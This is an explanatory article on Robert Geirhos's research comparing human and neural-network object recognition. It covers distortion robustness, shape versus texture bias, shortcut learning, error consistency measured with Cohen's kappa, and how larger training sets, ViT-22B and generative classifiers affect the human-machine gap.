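# Robert Geirhos on whether more training data closes the robustness gap between human and machine vision

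## Who Robert Geirhos is and how he measures the gap

Robert Geirhos is a research scientist at Google DeepMind who compares how people and neural networks recognise objects in images. Researchers in his field have long asked whether training on more images will make networks match human performance. His answer is that far more data makes a network robust, meaning that it still recognises objects in pictures that are noisy, faded or drawn in an odd style. But in his view the extra data does not give the network human-like vision, because it still fails on different pictures from the ones people get wrong.

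In his single-author article *Do machines see like humans?*, Geirhos (2022) reports that he and his colleagues had not expected the amount of training data to matter more than the type of model. Standard models trained on very large datasets matched or beat people on distorted images, and "to a certain degree" they also began to fail on the same images as people. None of these models closely imitated the brain. Geirhos compares the urge to copy biology to early flying machines with feathers and flapping wings, whereas working aircraft came from an understanding of aerodynamics.

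Geirhos received his doctorate from the University of Tübingen in 2022 under the vision scientist Felix Wichmann. His thesis, *To err is human?* (2022), combines six projects that use methods from psychophysics, the experimental study of how perception depends on what a person is shown. Geirhos compared the decisions of humans and machines because, he argued, a machine's decisions are what affect people. Many earlier studies had instead compared activity inside a network with the firing of nerve cells. ELLIS, a European network of AI research institutions, gave him a prize for this work, according to the University of Tübingen's *Tübingen alumnus Robert Geirhos receives 2023 ELLIS PhD Award* (2023). Most of the papers behind the thesis were co-written, with Wichmann, Matthias Bethge and Wieland Brendel as the most frequent senior authors.

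### Recognition under noise

A deep neural network has many layers of simple units, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between units. In 2012 a network called AlexNet won the yearly contest on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. It cut the best error rate from 25.8% to 16.4%, as Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) recount in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that scans an image with small filters, and its successors soon reached human accuracy on such photographs. Some vision scientists began using them as models of human vision.

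However, the contest's test photographs came from the same source as its training photographs, so success on ImageNet did not guarantee success on out-of-distribution (OOD) images. These differ systematically from anything in the training set, as a sketch differs from a photograph.

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues had people and networks sort images into 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of visual noise for another 200, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on a category. The short exposure and the noise patch were meant to make the comparison fair. Signals pass through the tested networks once, from input to output, whereas the brain also sends signals back from later areas to earlier ones, and the noise patch limits that feedback. The team mapped each network's 1,000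 categories onto the same 16, so random guessing would score 6.25%.

Without added noise, the network VGG-16 classified 89.9% of images correctly, compared with 80.5% for people. When the team randomly shifted the brightness of every pixel by up to a tenth of the range from black to white, people's accuracy fell to 75.1% and VGG-16's to 44.0%. Another network, GoogLeNet, fell from 81.7% to 34.0%. The networks also made different kinds of mistakes from people. Under heavier noise, AlexNet labelled 92% of all images "bottle" and GoogLeNet 86%, while people still spread their answers over the 16 categories.

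Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, widened the comparison to twelve distortions, 82,880 trials and three networks (GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152). People and networks handled changes of colour about equally well. People did slightly better on low contrast, and outperformed the networks by a larger margin on blur, rotation and uniform noise (the random brightness shifts of the earlier experiment). Wichmann and Geirhos later noted that at one level of uniform noise, people still got 50–60% right while every tested network was essentially at chance. Most of these experiments had only five or six participants, but each person judged more than a thousand images, and a difference that large is hard to attribute to the choice of observers.

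A lifetime of practice with fog, rain and snow seems a weak explanation for people's advantage over networks, because people also did better on a distortion that hardly anyone sees outside a laboratory. The 2017 experiments included "eidolons", images scrambled by computer to evoke the look of objects in the corner of the eye. At the strength where people and networks differed most, people recognised 75.3% of the fully coherent eidolons and the networks recognised 38.3%.

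To test whether networks struggled with distorted images because they were unfamiliar, Jonas Rauber trained new networks from scratch for the 2018 study, each on images with one distortion. They used a standard design called ResNet-50. Each network beat people by a wide margin on its own distortion, so neither the design nor the training method prevented networks from learning to handle distortions. Very little of this improvement carried over to other distortions. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, stayed close to chance on uniform noise, though the two look much alike to people. The team then trained networks on eight distortions at once, leaving out one type of noise. These networks scored about 11 to 14% on the omitted noise, while a network trained on that noise scored above 70%.

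Geirhos and colleagues concluded that no one can train a network on every distortion, because the possible distortions are unlimited. That is a strong argument against adding distortions to the training data one by one. It doesn't show what training on vastly more ordinary photographs would do, since their networks had learned from only about a fifth of ImageNet.

### Shape and texture

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018), presented at a conference in 2019, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues tested the idea that convolutional networks recognise objects mainly by surface texture, such as fur, skin or a repeated pattern. This could explain why a little noise does so much damage. The usual account held that early layers detect edges, middle layers join edges into parts such as wheels, and late layers join parts into whole shapes. On that account, noise that leaves the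 outline of a car visible should not change the network's answer.

Networks recognised black silhouettes and line drawings far less well than people did. But such pictures also look quite unlike photographs, which alone could explain the failures. The team therefore made 1,280 cue-conflict images, each with the shape of one object and the texture of another. The best known shows a cat with elephant skin. The team used only source pictures that all four tested networks classified correctly, and told people that there was no right or wrong answer.

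People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture. This share is the shape bias, and the remainder is the texture bias. ResNet-50, which classified the cat as an Indian elephant, had a shape bias of 22.1%. The other three networks ranged from 17.2% (VGG-16) to 42.9% (AlexNet).

The cause lay largely in the training images. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's shape, still had the right category among its five best guesses for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. A network can therefore solve much of ImageNet using local texture alone. The team then repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which kept the shapes but made the textures useless for identifying objects. On this new dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a network with the same small-patch design scored only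 10.0% by the same measure, even after training on it.

A full ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images had a shape bias of 81%, up from 22%. It also withstood every distortion except blur better than the ordinary version did, although its training had included none of them. The network design and the number of images were the same, so the cue the network used and its robustness depended on what the images contained, not just on how many there were.

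### Shortcuts

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, placed texture bias in a larger family of failures. They define a shortcut as a decision rule that works on standard test data but fails under changed conditions. One of their examples is a system that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from several hospitals but not in scans from new ones. The system had learned little about pneumonia and relied instead on identifying the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and on how common pneumonia was there.

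A conventional test cannot expose such a rule. Developers usually split one pool of images at random into a training set and a test set, so any accidental clue that is common in the training set is also common in the test set. The rule based on the token and the rule based on the lungs both score well. Developers can tell them apart only by testing on images from elsewhere, which is why Geirhos puts so much weight on OOD tests.

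In the same paper, Geirhos and colleagues argued that shortcuts by no means disappear when a dataset grows by orders of magnitude, because large datasets have systematic biases too. Most photographed cows stand on grass, for example, however many photographs are collected. In their view, data alone rarely determines which rule a network will learn. The rule also depends on the network's inductive bias, the assumptions built into it before it sees any data, including its architecture. They based this argument on examples and general reasoning, and the large-scale comparison with human observers came later.

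### From counting errors to comparing them

The simpler of Geirhos's two main measures is OOD accuracy, the share of OOD images that a person or model categorizes correctly, averaged over test sets and the strengths of each distortion. The distortion robustness gap is the difference between human and model OOD accuracy.

Accuracy measures how many images an observer recognises, but not which ones. Two observers who each recognise 80 images out of 100 get the same score whether they miss the same 20 images or two entirely separate sets of 20. If they miss the same images, they find the same things difficult, but if they have no errors in common, they are probably relying on different features of the image.

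Counting how often two observers agree is also not enough, because high accuracy alone guarantees frequent agreement. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) point out in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* that two observers with 95% accuracy must agree on at least 90% of images, even if they never make a mistake on the same one.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtracted it. Their measure, error consistency, is how far two observers are right and wrong on the same images, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. It uses Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and doctors had long used to compare the judgements of two raters:

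κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of images on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Expected agreement is what that share would be if their errors were independent, which is pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) for observers with accuracies p and q.

If a person is right on 80% of images and a model is right on 70%, then by chance both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 of the images and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06, for an expected agreement of 0.62. If they actually agree on 0.72, kappa is (0.72 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.10 / 0.38, or about 0.26. Out of 100 images, both would then fail on 11, compared with 6 by chance.

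A kappa of 0 means that two observers agree no more often than they would if their errors were independent, and 1 means that they succeed and fail on exactly the same images. A negative kappa means that they tend to fail on different images. The two observers with 80 correct answers each would have a kappa of 1 if they missed the same 20 images and −0.25 if they missed separate sets. Kappa cannot reach 1 when the observers differ in accuracy. The person and the model in the worked example can agree on at most 90 images in 100, so their kappa cannot exceed about 0.74.

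A low kappa is more informative than a high one. Two observers who use the same strategy should misclassify the same images, so chance-level consistency is evidence against a shared strategy. High consistency doesn't prove that they share a strategy, because different processes can produce the same output. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, which sort a list in different steps but always return the same result.

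On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa was 0.331 between two people and 0.068 between a person and ResNet-50. The human figure is the sensible benchmark because people do not agree perfectly with one another either. Geirhos uses the term "consistency gap" for how far human-to-model consistency falls below human-to-human consistency.

CORnet-S, a network modeled on the brain, did no better. It has recurrent connections, which feed signals back through the network, and its developers had presented it as the best current model of the primate brain's object-recognition pathway. Its kappa with people was 0.066, slightly below the 0.080 of AlexNet, a design from 2012. Its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711, so on this evidence its errors were much like those of an ordinary network, despite its brain-inspired design.

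Error consistency can be measured only if every observer judges the same images. In the 2018 distortion study, each person saw a new random selection, so the human answers could be used to calculate accuracies but not kappas. For the 2021 benchmark, the Tübingen group collected new answers for all twelve distortions, this time showing several people the same images.

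## The 2021 study: larger datasets raise accuracy more than they align errors

Once Geirhos and colleagues had several people's answers for every image, they could ask which recent developments in machine learning had brought networks closer to human vision. Geirhos and Wieland Brendel had the idea for the study, and Geirhos led it and wrote the paper with help from his co-authors.

Ninety people gave 85,120 answers to images from 17 out-of-distribution (OOD) datasets. Twelve datasets use the distortions of the 2018 study, such as noise, blur, low contrast and rotation. The other five contain sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images, and photographs repainted in a painting's style. People again saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise mask, and chose one of 16 categories. Only four to ten people judged each dataset, but each gave between 160 and 1,280 answers,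 in a darkened room with a calibrated screen. The team preferred this to a large online sample because they could control timing, contrast and viewing distance. They released the images, the human answers and the testing code as a public benchmark called model-vs-human.

"Human-level" accuracy in this study means people's accuracy after a brief glimpse, and they might do better with more time. The benchmark scores also leave out undistorted images and any distortion strength at which people averaged below 20% accuracy, because comparing errors is pointless when people are guessing.

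The team tested 52 models. Of these, 24 were standard convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, which has just over a million images. The other 28 differed from them in training method, architecture, amount of training data, or several of these. The largest training set had 940 million images.

### New training methods and architectures

Eight of the models were self-supervised, which means they learned from pictures without labels. This made little difference, although many researchers thought it closer to how people learn, since children don't get millions of labelled examples. Five of the eight had OOD accuracies between 0.468 and 0.571, compared with 0.559 for an ordinary ResNet-50, and all eight had lower error consistency with people than ResNet-50.

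The other three, all versions of a model called SimCLR, did better on uniform noise, low contrast and images stripped of their coarse structure. SimCLR's training alters images with random cropping, colour changes and blur. The team found that networks trained with labels on images altered in the same way were just as robust, so the improvement came from the alterations rather than the absence of labels.

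That result covers only self-supervised versions of ResNet-50 from 2021 or earlier. *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?* (2026) tested a model from a newer self-supervised family, DINOv3, on a different task, predicting people's judgments of how much two four-sided shapes differ. The DINOv3 model accounted for most of what the researchers could predict about those judgments, while a convolutional network added almost nothing.

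Adversarial training made a network's errors more human-like but lowered its accuracy on random distortions. In this method, developers train a network on images with tiny alterations calculated to fool it. Geirhos and colleagues tested five versions of ResNet-50, one without adversarial training and four with increasing strengths of it. The strongest training lowered the network's OOD accuracy from 0.545 to 0.501, and turning an image by 90 degrees cut its accuracy by 50%. Yet shape bias rose with every increase in strength, and error consistency with people rose from 0.178 to 0.240 without any additional photographs. Shape bias and robustness had increased together in the earlier experiment with repainted images, but here they moved in opposite directions.

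Vision transformers came closer to what the team had hoped for. They cut an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches early, whereas convolutional networks start with small neighbourhoods. The best of them, ViT-L, scored 0.733 after training on 14 million images, above the human average. A version the paper lists as trained on ImageNet alone scored 0.706.

### The effect of more data

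The largest improvement in OOD accuracy came from larger training sets. The twelve models trained on more than ImageNet had an average OOD accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the other forty. Their average error consistency with people was 0.23, compared with 0.19. Individual models varied a good deal:

| Model | Training images | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
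| ResNet-50 | 1 million | 0.559 | 0.208 |
| BiT-M (ResNet-50x1) | 14 million | 0.654 | 0.240 |
| Noisy Student (EfficientNet-L2) | 300 million | 0.829 | 0.169 |
| CLIP (ViT-B) | 400 million | 0.708 | 0.281 |
| SWSL (ResNet-50) | 940 million | 0.677 | 0.211 |

The first two rows and the last are the closest to a fair comparison, because all three networks use a version of ResNet-50. Increasing the training set from 1 million to 14 million images raised accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, and a further 67-fold increase, to 940 million, added only 2.3 more. Error consistency rose with the first increase, then fell almost to its starting value with the second.

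Even these three models differ in more than the number of training images. BiT-M learned from labelled photographs, while SWSL combined rough tags from the web with labels assigned by another network. Noisy Student also learned from labels assigned by an earlier network, and it is a much larger model. CLIP, made by OpenAI, learned to match pictures with the text found with them online. So the table cannot show the effect of changing only the number of images.

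To separate the effects of dataset size, architecture and self-supervision, the team fitted two linear regressions to the 52 models, one for out-of-distribution accuracy and one for error consistency. Training on a large dataset had a clear effect on both (p = 5 × 10⁻⁹ for accuracy and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for consistency). Using a transformer instead of a convolutional network had a significant main effect on error consistency (p = 0.019) but not on accuracy (p = 0.855), although the accuracy gained from more data depended on the architecture. Self-supervision had no significant main effect on consistency (p = 0.10).

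However, the regressions coded dataset size only as "small" (ImageNet) or "large" (anything more). Because they grouped 14 million images with 940 million, they cannot show whether accuracy keeps rising as a dataset grows. They also cannot separate size from diversity, since a larger collection usually has more kinds of object, more settings and more styles of picture, any of which might explain the gain. Eight of the twelve "large" models used 14 million images, so the result is stronger evidence about going from ImageNet to 14 million images than about going to a billion.

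The regressions also had no term for the size of the network. Djolonga, Yung and colleagues, in *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), found that larger training sets and larger models made networks significantly more robust. Their result supports the claim that data matters, but it suggests that some of the improvement comes from model size. Similarly, one of the SimCLR models, a widened ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, matched the score of 0.677 achieved by the SWSL network, which was trained on 940 million images.

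### Why the errors still differ

Noisy Student shows that a model can be accurate without making especially human-like errors. The model and people were both right or both wrong on 76.4% of images, the highest rate for any model in the study. But after correction for chance, its consistency with people was only 0.169, lower than that of an ordinary ResNet-50.

The averages also combine two groups of datasets with different results. In five datasets (sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, cue-conflict images and blurred images), higher OOD accuracy almost perfectly predicted more human-like errors. On sketches, CLIP and SWSL were the first models to agree more with people than with standard networks. In the other twelve datasets, which include noise, contrast, rotation and the eidolons, more robust models did not make more human-like errors.

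Geirhos and colleagues noted that people were still more accurate than the models on the five datasets, while the best models had overtaken people on the twelve. This may explain part of the split, because kappa cannot be high when two observers differ greatly in accuracy. If a person recognises 60% of a set of noisy images, a model that also recognises 60% could reach a kappa of 1. A model that recognises 90% can agree with the person on at most 70% of the images. Chance alone would give 58% agreement, so the model's kappa cannot exceed 0.12 / 0.42, or about 0.29. Greater accuracy therefore raises the limit on kappa until the model matches people, and lowers it after that.

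Klein, Meyen and colleagues, including Brendel and Felix Wichmann, two senior authors of the 2021 study, examined this problem in detail in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025). They considered a model that copies a person's result, right or wrong, on some fraction of images and otherwise succeeds or fails independently. If the model and the person are equally accurate, kappa equals that fraction, so a kappa of 0.28 would mean copying on 28% of images. If their accuracies differ, kappa also depends on the difference, and a model can seem less human simply because it makes fewer mistakes. The difference drops out of the formula if people get exactly half the images right, so Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that are about that hard for people.

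Comparisons between people have an advantage here too, because people's accuracies are usually closer to one another than to a model's. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) likewise attributes at least part of the low consistency between people and models to differences in accuracy. Noisy Student's poor score is therefore weak evidence that it sees less like a person than ResNet-50 does.

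The 2021 scores also had no error bars. Klein and colleagues added them by randomly resampling the recorded answers 10,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating every score each time. People still agreed more with one another than with the models, and the ranking of models stayed broadly similar from sample to sample (an average Kendall's tau of 0.88, where 1 means an identical order). But every model's 95% confidence interval overlapped those of its neighbours in the ranking, so the difference between 0.208 for ResNet-50 and 0.211 for SWSL is too small to rank one above the other.

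With 400 images, the confidence interval for a single comparison can be about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between human-to-human and human-to-model consistency. Each condition in the 2021 study had 160 to 640 images, but Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000.

The gap remains in newer results. In *LAION-C* (2025), a benchmark designed for models trained on web-scale data, Fanfei Li, Geirhos and colleagues found that consistency between people and models ranged from 0.15 to 0.45, and they judged the remaining differences "still quite large". On the leaderboard in bethgelab's *modelvshuman*, the code repository for the 2021 benchmark, a vision transformer with 22 billion parameters only equals CLIP's 0.281.

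Models compare more favourably with people on coarser measures. *The Comparison of Human and Machine Performance in Object Recognition* (2026) reports that vision transformers and CoCa, a model trained on images and text, matched or exceeded human accuracy, and that their overall response patterns were closer to people's than those of convolutional networks were. However, two observers can find the same kinds of image hard and still fail on different images within each kind.

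### What made CLIP different

CLIP had the highest error consistency of the 52 models, and on average across the 17 datasets its accuracy was also the closest to people's. Geirhos and colleagues tested three possible reasons.

They doubted that the amount of data alone explained it, because Noisy Student had trained on a comparable 300 million images and had a low error consistency. They acknowledged that the two models had learned from different kinds of label. Another problem with the comparison is that Noisy Student was so much more accurate than people that its kappa could not have been very high.

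Better labels were another possibility, since about 6% of ImageNet's labels are wrong. The team had CLIP relabel all 1.3 million ImageNet images, then trained one new ResNet-50 on CLIP's single best answer for each image and another on the probabilities it gave to every category. The second network reproduced CLIP's probabilities on ImageNet photographs almost exactly, but neither network was much more robust to distorted images or much more human-like than an ordinary ResNet-50.

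The last candidate was CLIP's method of learning from images and text together. OpenAI had also trained a version of CLIP with a ResNet-50 in place of the vision transformer. This version did "astonishingly" poorly on nearly all the OOD datasets, despite CLIP's huge collection of images and captions. The team concluded that CLIP's success depended on the combination of its architecture and its training method. The ResNet-50 version's poor results are the clearest evidence in the study that a very large dataset alone does not make a network robust.

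Some kinds of test image may also have been familiar to CLIP. Its training set of 400 million web images probably includes many greyscale and low-contrast photographs, so its good results on the greyscale and low-contrast tests may be partly due to training on similar images. The team thought the training set was unlikely to contain many eidolons or cue-conflict images.

### Why models agree with one another

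Most models failed on the same images, which tended to differ from the ones people got wrong. Standard, self-supervised and adversarially trained networks formed one large cluster with the vision transformers on sketches. Geirhos and colleagues suggested that shortcuts could explain why the models shared errors. If an easy rule worked on a dataset, any sufficiently flexible network would learn it, whatever its design, so networks trained on the same data would rely on the same rules and fail on the same images.

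The team tested two predictions of this idea on the five datasets that do not vary the strength of a distortion. One was that two different networks trained on the same data should agree more than two identical networks trained on different data. The other was that ResNet-50 should agree more with a flexible network, the small vision transformer ViT-S, than with a severely restricted one. For the restricted network they used BagNet-9, which sees only patches of 9 by 9 pixels. The table gives each network's error consistency with an ordinary ResNet-50:

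| Network compared with ResNet-50 | Sketch | Stylized | Edge | Silhouette | Cue conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, same training data | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| ResNet-50 trained on Stylized-ImageNet | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| ViT-S | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| BagNet-9 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.32 | 0.14 | 0.44 |

Both predictions held on all five datasets, though narrowly for silhouettes in the first test and for cue-conflict images in the second. The first result is more persuasive, because changing the pictures altered a network's errors more than changing its design did. The second is harder to interpret, because if BagNet-9 recognised far fewer of these images than ResNet-50, that alone would have lowered its kappa. The team called the hypothesis a starting point and said it might be wrong.

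If this explanation is right, it also shows why new architectures and training methods had done so little to make errors more human-like. Those changes affected how a network learned but left the same shortcuts in its training images. A larger dataset can help if it makes some of those shortcuts less reliable, but it may contain others.

### How Geirhos read the results

In the paper, Geirhos and colleagues said they had "mixed feelings" about the benefits of larger datasets. They found it intellectually disappointing that more data had achieved so much when cognitive science and neuroscience had produced so many ideas for better architectures. They also worried that few university groups could afford training at that scale. But they were excited that some models had begun to make human-like decisions about individual images, which is a much stricter test than matching people's overall accuracy.

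Writing alone in 2022, Geirhos warned researchers against the "biological realism trap", his name for the urge to copy biology, which had led people to build flying machines with feathers. He cited the computer scientist Rich Sutton, whose essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods with more computing power eventually beat systems built on human knowledge. A talk from the same year, titled *The bittersweet lesson* after Sutton's essay, presents the progress of models trained on large datasets as exciting news for researchers who want faithful models of human vision.

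The 2021 results give only limited support to this broader lesson. Geirhos pointed out that larger datasets had helped far more than self-supervised learning, which he described as biologically inspired. But the study did not test self-supervised models on hundreds of millions of images, so it could not show what combining them would achieve. He also noted that none of the most human-like models had recurrent connections, which many researchers had thought crucial. But the experiments used brief exposures and a noise mask to limit the role of recurrent processing in people, so the benchmark was unlikely to reveal the value of recurrent connections in a model.

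## The 22-billion-parameter vision transformer and later large models

The largest training set in the 2021 study had 940 million images. In *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues (2023) trained a model called ViT-22B on about 4 billion images with semi-automatic labels in 30,000 categories. ViT-22B has 22 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 4 billion for ViT-e, the largest earlier vision transformer of the same type.

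Geirhos is one of the paper's 42 authors, but not one of the six listed as core contributors. The part closest to his work is a short section on human alignment, which uses the model-vs-human benchmark. He should not get particular credit for the methods used to train such a large model or for the results on fairness, video and depth.

Before the comparison with people, the team fine-tuned ViT-22B on ImageNet, which means that they trained it further on that smaller dataset. They made three versions, for images 224, 384 and 560 pixels wide. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, list their scores:

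| ViT-22B version | OOD accuracy | Penalty for differing from human accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 224 pixels | 0.837 | 0.030 | 0.197 |
| 384 pixels | 0.798 | 0.018 | 0.258 |
| 560 pixels | 0.639 | 0.022 | 0.281 |

The 224-pixel version of the model had the highest accuracy, the 384-pixel version came closest to human accuracy, and the 560-pixel version's errors were the most human-like. In Google's announcement, *Scaling vision transformers to 22 billion parameters*, Padlewski and Djolonga (2023) wrote that "many important differences" between human and model perception remained.

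The improvements over older models were small for such an increase in data. Noisy Student, trained on 300 million images, was almost as accurate as the best version, and CLIP, trained on 400 million, made errors that were just as human-like. These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of data, but the comparison gives little reason to expect that ten times as many images will close the consistency gap.

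The three versions were also trained on the same 4 billion images, yet their error consistency ranged from 0.197 to 0.281. That spread is about twice the average difference between models with large and small training sets in the 2021 study. Some of it may come from the versions' different accuracies, which also affect kappa.

### What a shape bias of 87% means

The 384-pixel version had a shape bias of 87%, the highest of any vision model at the time. People average 96%, and most earlier models scored roughly 20–30%. The formula is:

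shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

The shape bias calculation excludes answers that match neither the shape nor the texture. If model A gives 870 shape answers and 130 texture answers to the 1,280 cue-conflict images, its shape bias is 870 / 1,000, or 87%. A model B with 435 shape answers and 65 texture answers would also have a shape bias of 87% (435 / 500), but it would have matched neither cue on 780 images, compared with 280 for model A.

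Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024), in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, a paper with Geirhos as fourth of seven authors, point out that any model could reach a perfect shape bias by mislabelling every image it would otherwise classify by texture. They therefore also report cue accuracy, the share of images for which the answer matches either cue. It would be 78% for model A and 39% for model B. (In practice they leave out 80 of the 1,280 images, because the shape and texture in those belong to the same category.)

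ViT-22B probably resembles model A more than model B, since its 384-pixel version averaged almost 80% accuracy across the benchmark. But a high shape bias does not guarantee robustness or human-like errors. In the 2021 study, adversarial training raised shape bias but lowered accuracy on distorted images. CLIP had a shape bias of only 57% in the tests by Jaini and colleagues, yet its errors were slightly more human-like than those of the 384-pixel ViT-22B.

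### More data or a larger model?

ViT-22B had more training images and more parameters than the models in the 2021 study, so its results cannot be attributed to data alone. The human comparison included no 22-billion-parameter model trained on fewer images.

A comparison with the smaller ViT-e shows that increasing a model's size can improve robustness without additional training images. Both models trained on the same image collection, and after fine-tuning at 560 pixels they were almost equally accurate on ImageNet (90.7% for ViT-e and 90.6% for ViT-22B). On ObjectNet, a test set of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, ViT-e scored 72.5% and ViT-22B scored 76.7%.

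Djolonga and colleagues concluded from another task, estimating distances in driving scenes, that model size and dataset size both contributed substantially. Their evidence for dataset size was that ViT-e beat ViT-L, which had trained on less data. However, ViT-L is also a much smaller model, so that comparison does not isolate the effect of data either.

Fine-tuning raised ViT-22B's accuracy on ImageNet from 78.5% to 90.4% in the 384-pixel version, but on ObjectNet only from 66.9% to 74.6%. The team describes this as a loss of effective robustness, meaning accuracy on unfamiliar images beyond what a model's ImageNet accuracy would predict. All the human-alignment scores come from fine-tuned versions, so they reflect fine-tuning as well as training on the 4 billion images.

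### A test on which ViT-22B did badly

An appendix to the same paper reports evidence against human-like vision. Perceptual similarity tests measure whether a model's internal representations reflect which image patches look alike to people. Earlier research had found that the most accurate ImageNet classifiers tended to do worse on these tests, and the team wanted to know whether training on a larger, more diverse dataset would remove this trade-off.

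After being adapted to images of 64 by 64 pixels, ViT-22B classified 84.2% of ImageNet correctly. It had the best accuracy but the worst perceptual score, 64.9, compared with earlier models trained on ImageNet. An untrained ViT-22B scored 62.3, so training on billions of images had added only 2.6 points. A different way of measuring distance between representations raised the score to 66.2.

The adaptation to small images may have put ViT-22B at some disadvantage. Another plausible reason is that a classifier gains from ignoring differences that don't affect the category, such as a slight blur, even when people can easily see them. In that case, more labelled images might not help.

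### Generative classifiers

ViT-22B is a discriminative model, meaning it learned to map images directly to labels. Geirhos next worked with generative models, which learn to produce images. Jaini and colleagues turned three text-to-image models (Imagen, Stable Diffusion and Parti) into classifiers without further training.

Imagen and Stable Diffusion are diffusion models, which learn to remove random noise from pictures. To classify an image, the team added noise to it and had the model restore it once for each category, guided by a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog". They chose the category whose restored image was closest to the original:

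chosen category = the k that minimises E[ w(t) × ‖x − x̂(k, t)‖² ]

Here x is the original image, t is the amount of noise, and x̂(k, t) is the restoration for category k. E averages over many noisy copies, and w(t) gives more weight to copies with less noise. If all categories are equally likely beforehand, this approximates choosing the category that makes the image most probable under the model. Parti builds images piece by piece and gives that probability directly.

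Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, later tested another explanation for the results, using OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP. The table combines scores from both papers:

| Observer | Shape bias | OOD accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 96% | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| ViT-22B, 384 pixels | 87% | 0.80 | 0.26 |
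| Imagen | 99% | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 93% | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| Parti | 92% | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| ResNet-50 | 21% | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training | 57% | 0.57 | 0.24 |
| ResNet-50, noise in training and testing | 78% | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| OpenCLIP | 60% | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred test images | 96% | 0.72 | 0.37 |

All three generative models had a higher shape bias than ViT-22B, although they were smaller and had trained on less data. The amount of data therefore cannot explain the difference in shape bias. Imagen's errors were also the most human-like on record at the time. CapPa, a pair of generative models that write captions for images, had a lower shape bias than the three text-to-image models despite training on 9 billion image-text pairs.

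Jaini and colleagues suspected that diffusion training teaches a model to ignore fine detail, which carries most of the texture. To test this, they trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet images with the kind of noise used in diffusion training added to them. Its shape bias rose from 21% to 57%, and to 78% when they also added noise to the test images. Although 78% was closer to the human shape bias, the network at that level recognised fewer images than the ordinary ResNet-50 and made errors less like people's.

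Wolff and colleagues, who include Wichmann and Brendel, pointed to a simpler cause. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk the test images to 64 by 64 pixels for Imagen, which removes fine detail much as blurring does. When Wolff and colleagues shrank OpenCLIP's images the same way, its shape bias rose from 60% to 91% and its error consistency from 0.28 to 0.35, above Imagen's 0.31. Blurring the images raised error consistency even more, to 0.37.

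They argue that blur makes the comparison fairer, because the human eye and early visual processing also lose fine detail when an image appears for only 200 milliseconds. The 0.37 may be slightly inflated, since they used the benchmark itself to choose the amount of blur, but a filter based on separate measurements of human vision gave almost the same result (0.365). Blurring also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human average, which by itself makes a higher kappa possible.

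This is strong evidence against the idea that Imagen's human-like errors came from learning to generate images. Image size does not explain everything, because Stable Diffusion and Parti worked with larger images, of 512 and 256 pixels, and still had shape biases above 90%. But their errors were no more human-like than ViT-22B's. Changing the test images narrowed the consistency gap more than any known increase in training data.

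### Changing shape bias with a prompt

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's shape bias. When Jaini and colleagues tested CLIP with one prompt per category, it had a shape bias of 80% and an OOD accuracy of 0.55. When they averaged over 80 prompts, using the same model and training data, its shape bias fell to 57% and its accuracy rose to 0.71.

Gavrikov and colleagues studied this in vision language models, which connect an image-processing network to a language model and can answer questions about pictures. When given a neutral question and a list of categories, most of these models classified images by shape more often than by texture, with shape biases between 52.9% and 73.8%. The researchers then asked some of the models to identify the shape or the texture, and used another language model to search for more effective prompts.

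With these prompts, shape bias ranged from 49% to 72%, and accuracy changed little. Prompts usually pushed a model towards texture more easily than towards shape, and none brought a model near the human 96%. A model with a larger language component (34 billion parameters rather than 13 billion) was no easier to steer. People are only partly steerable too. In an earlier experiment by Geirhos and colleagues, telling people to ignore shape lowered their shape bias from 96% to about 70%.

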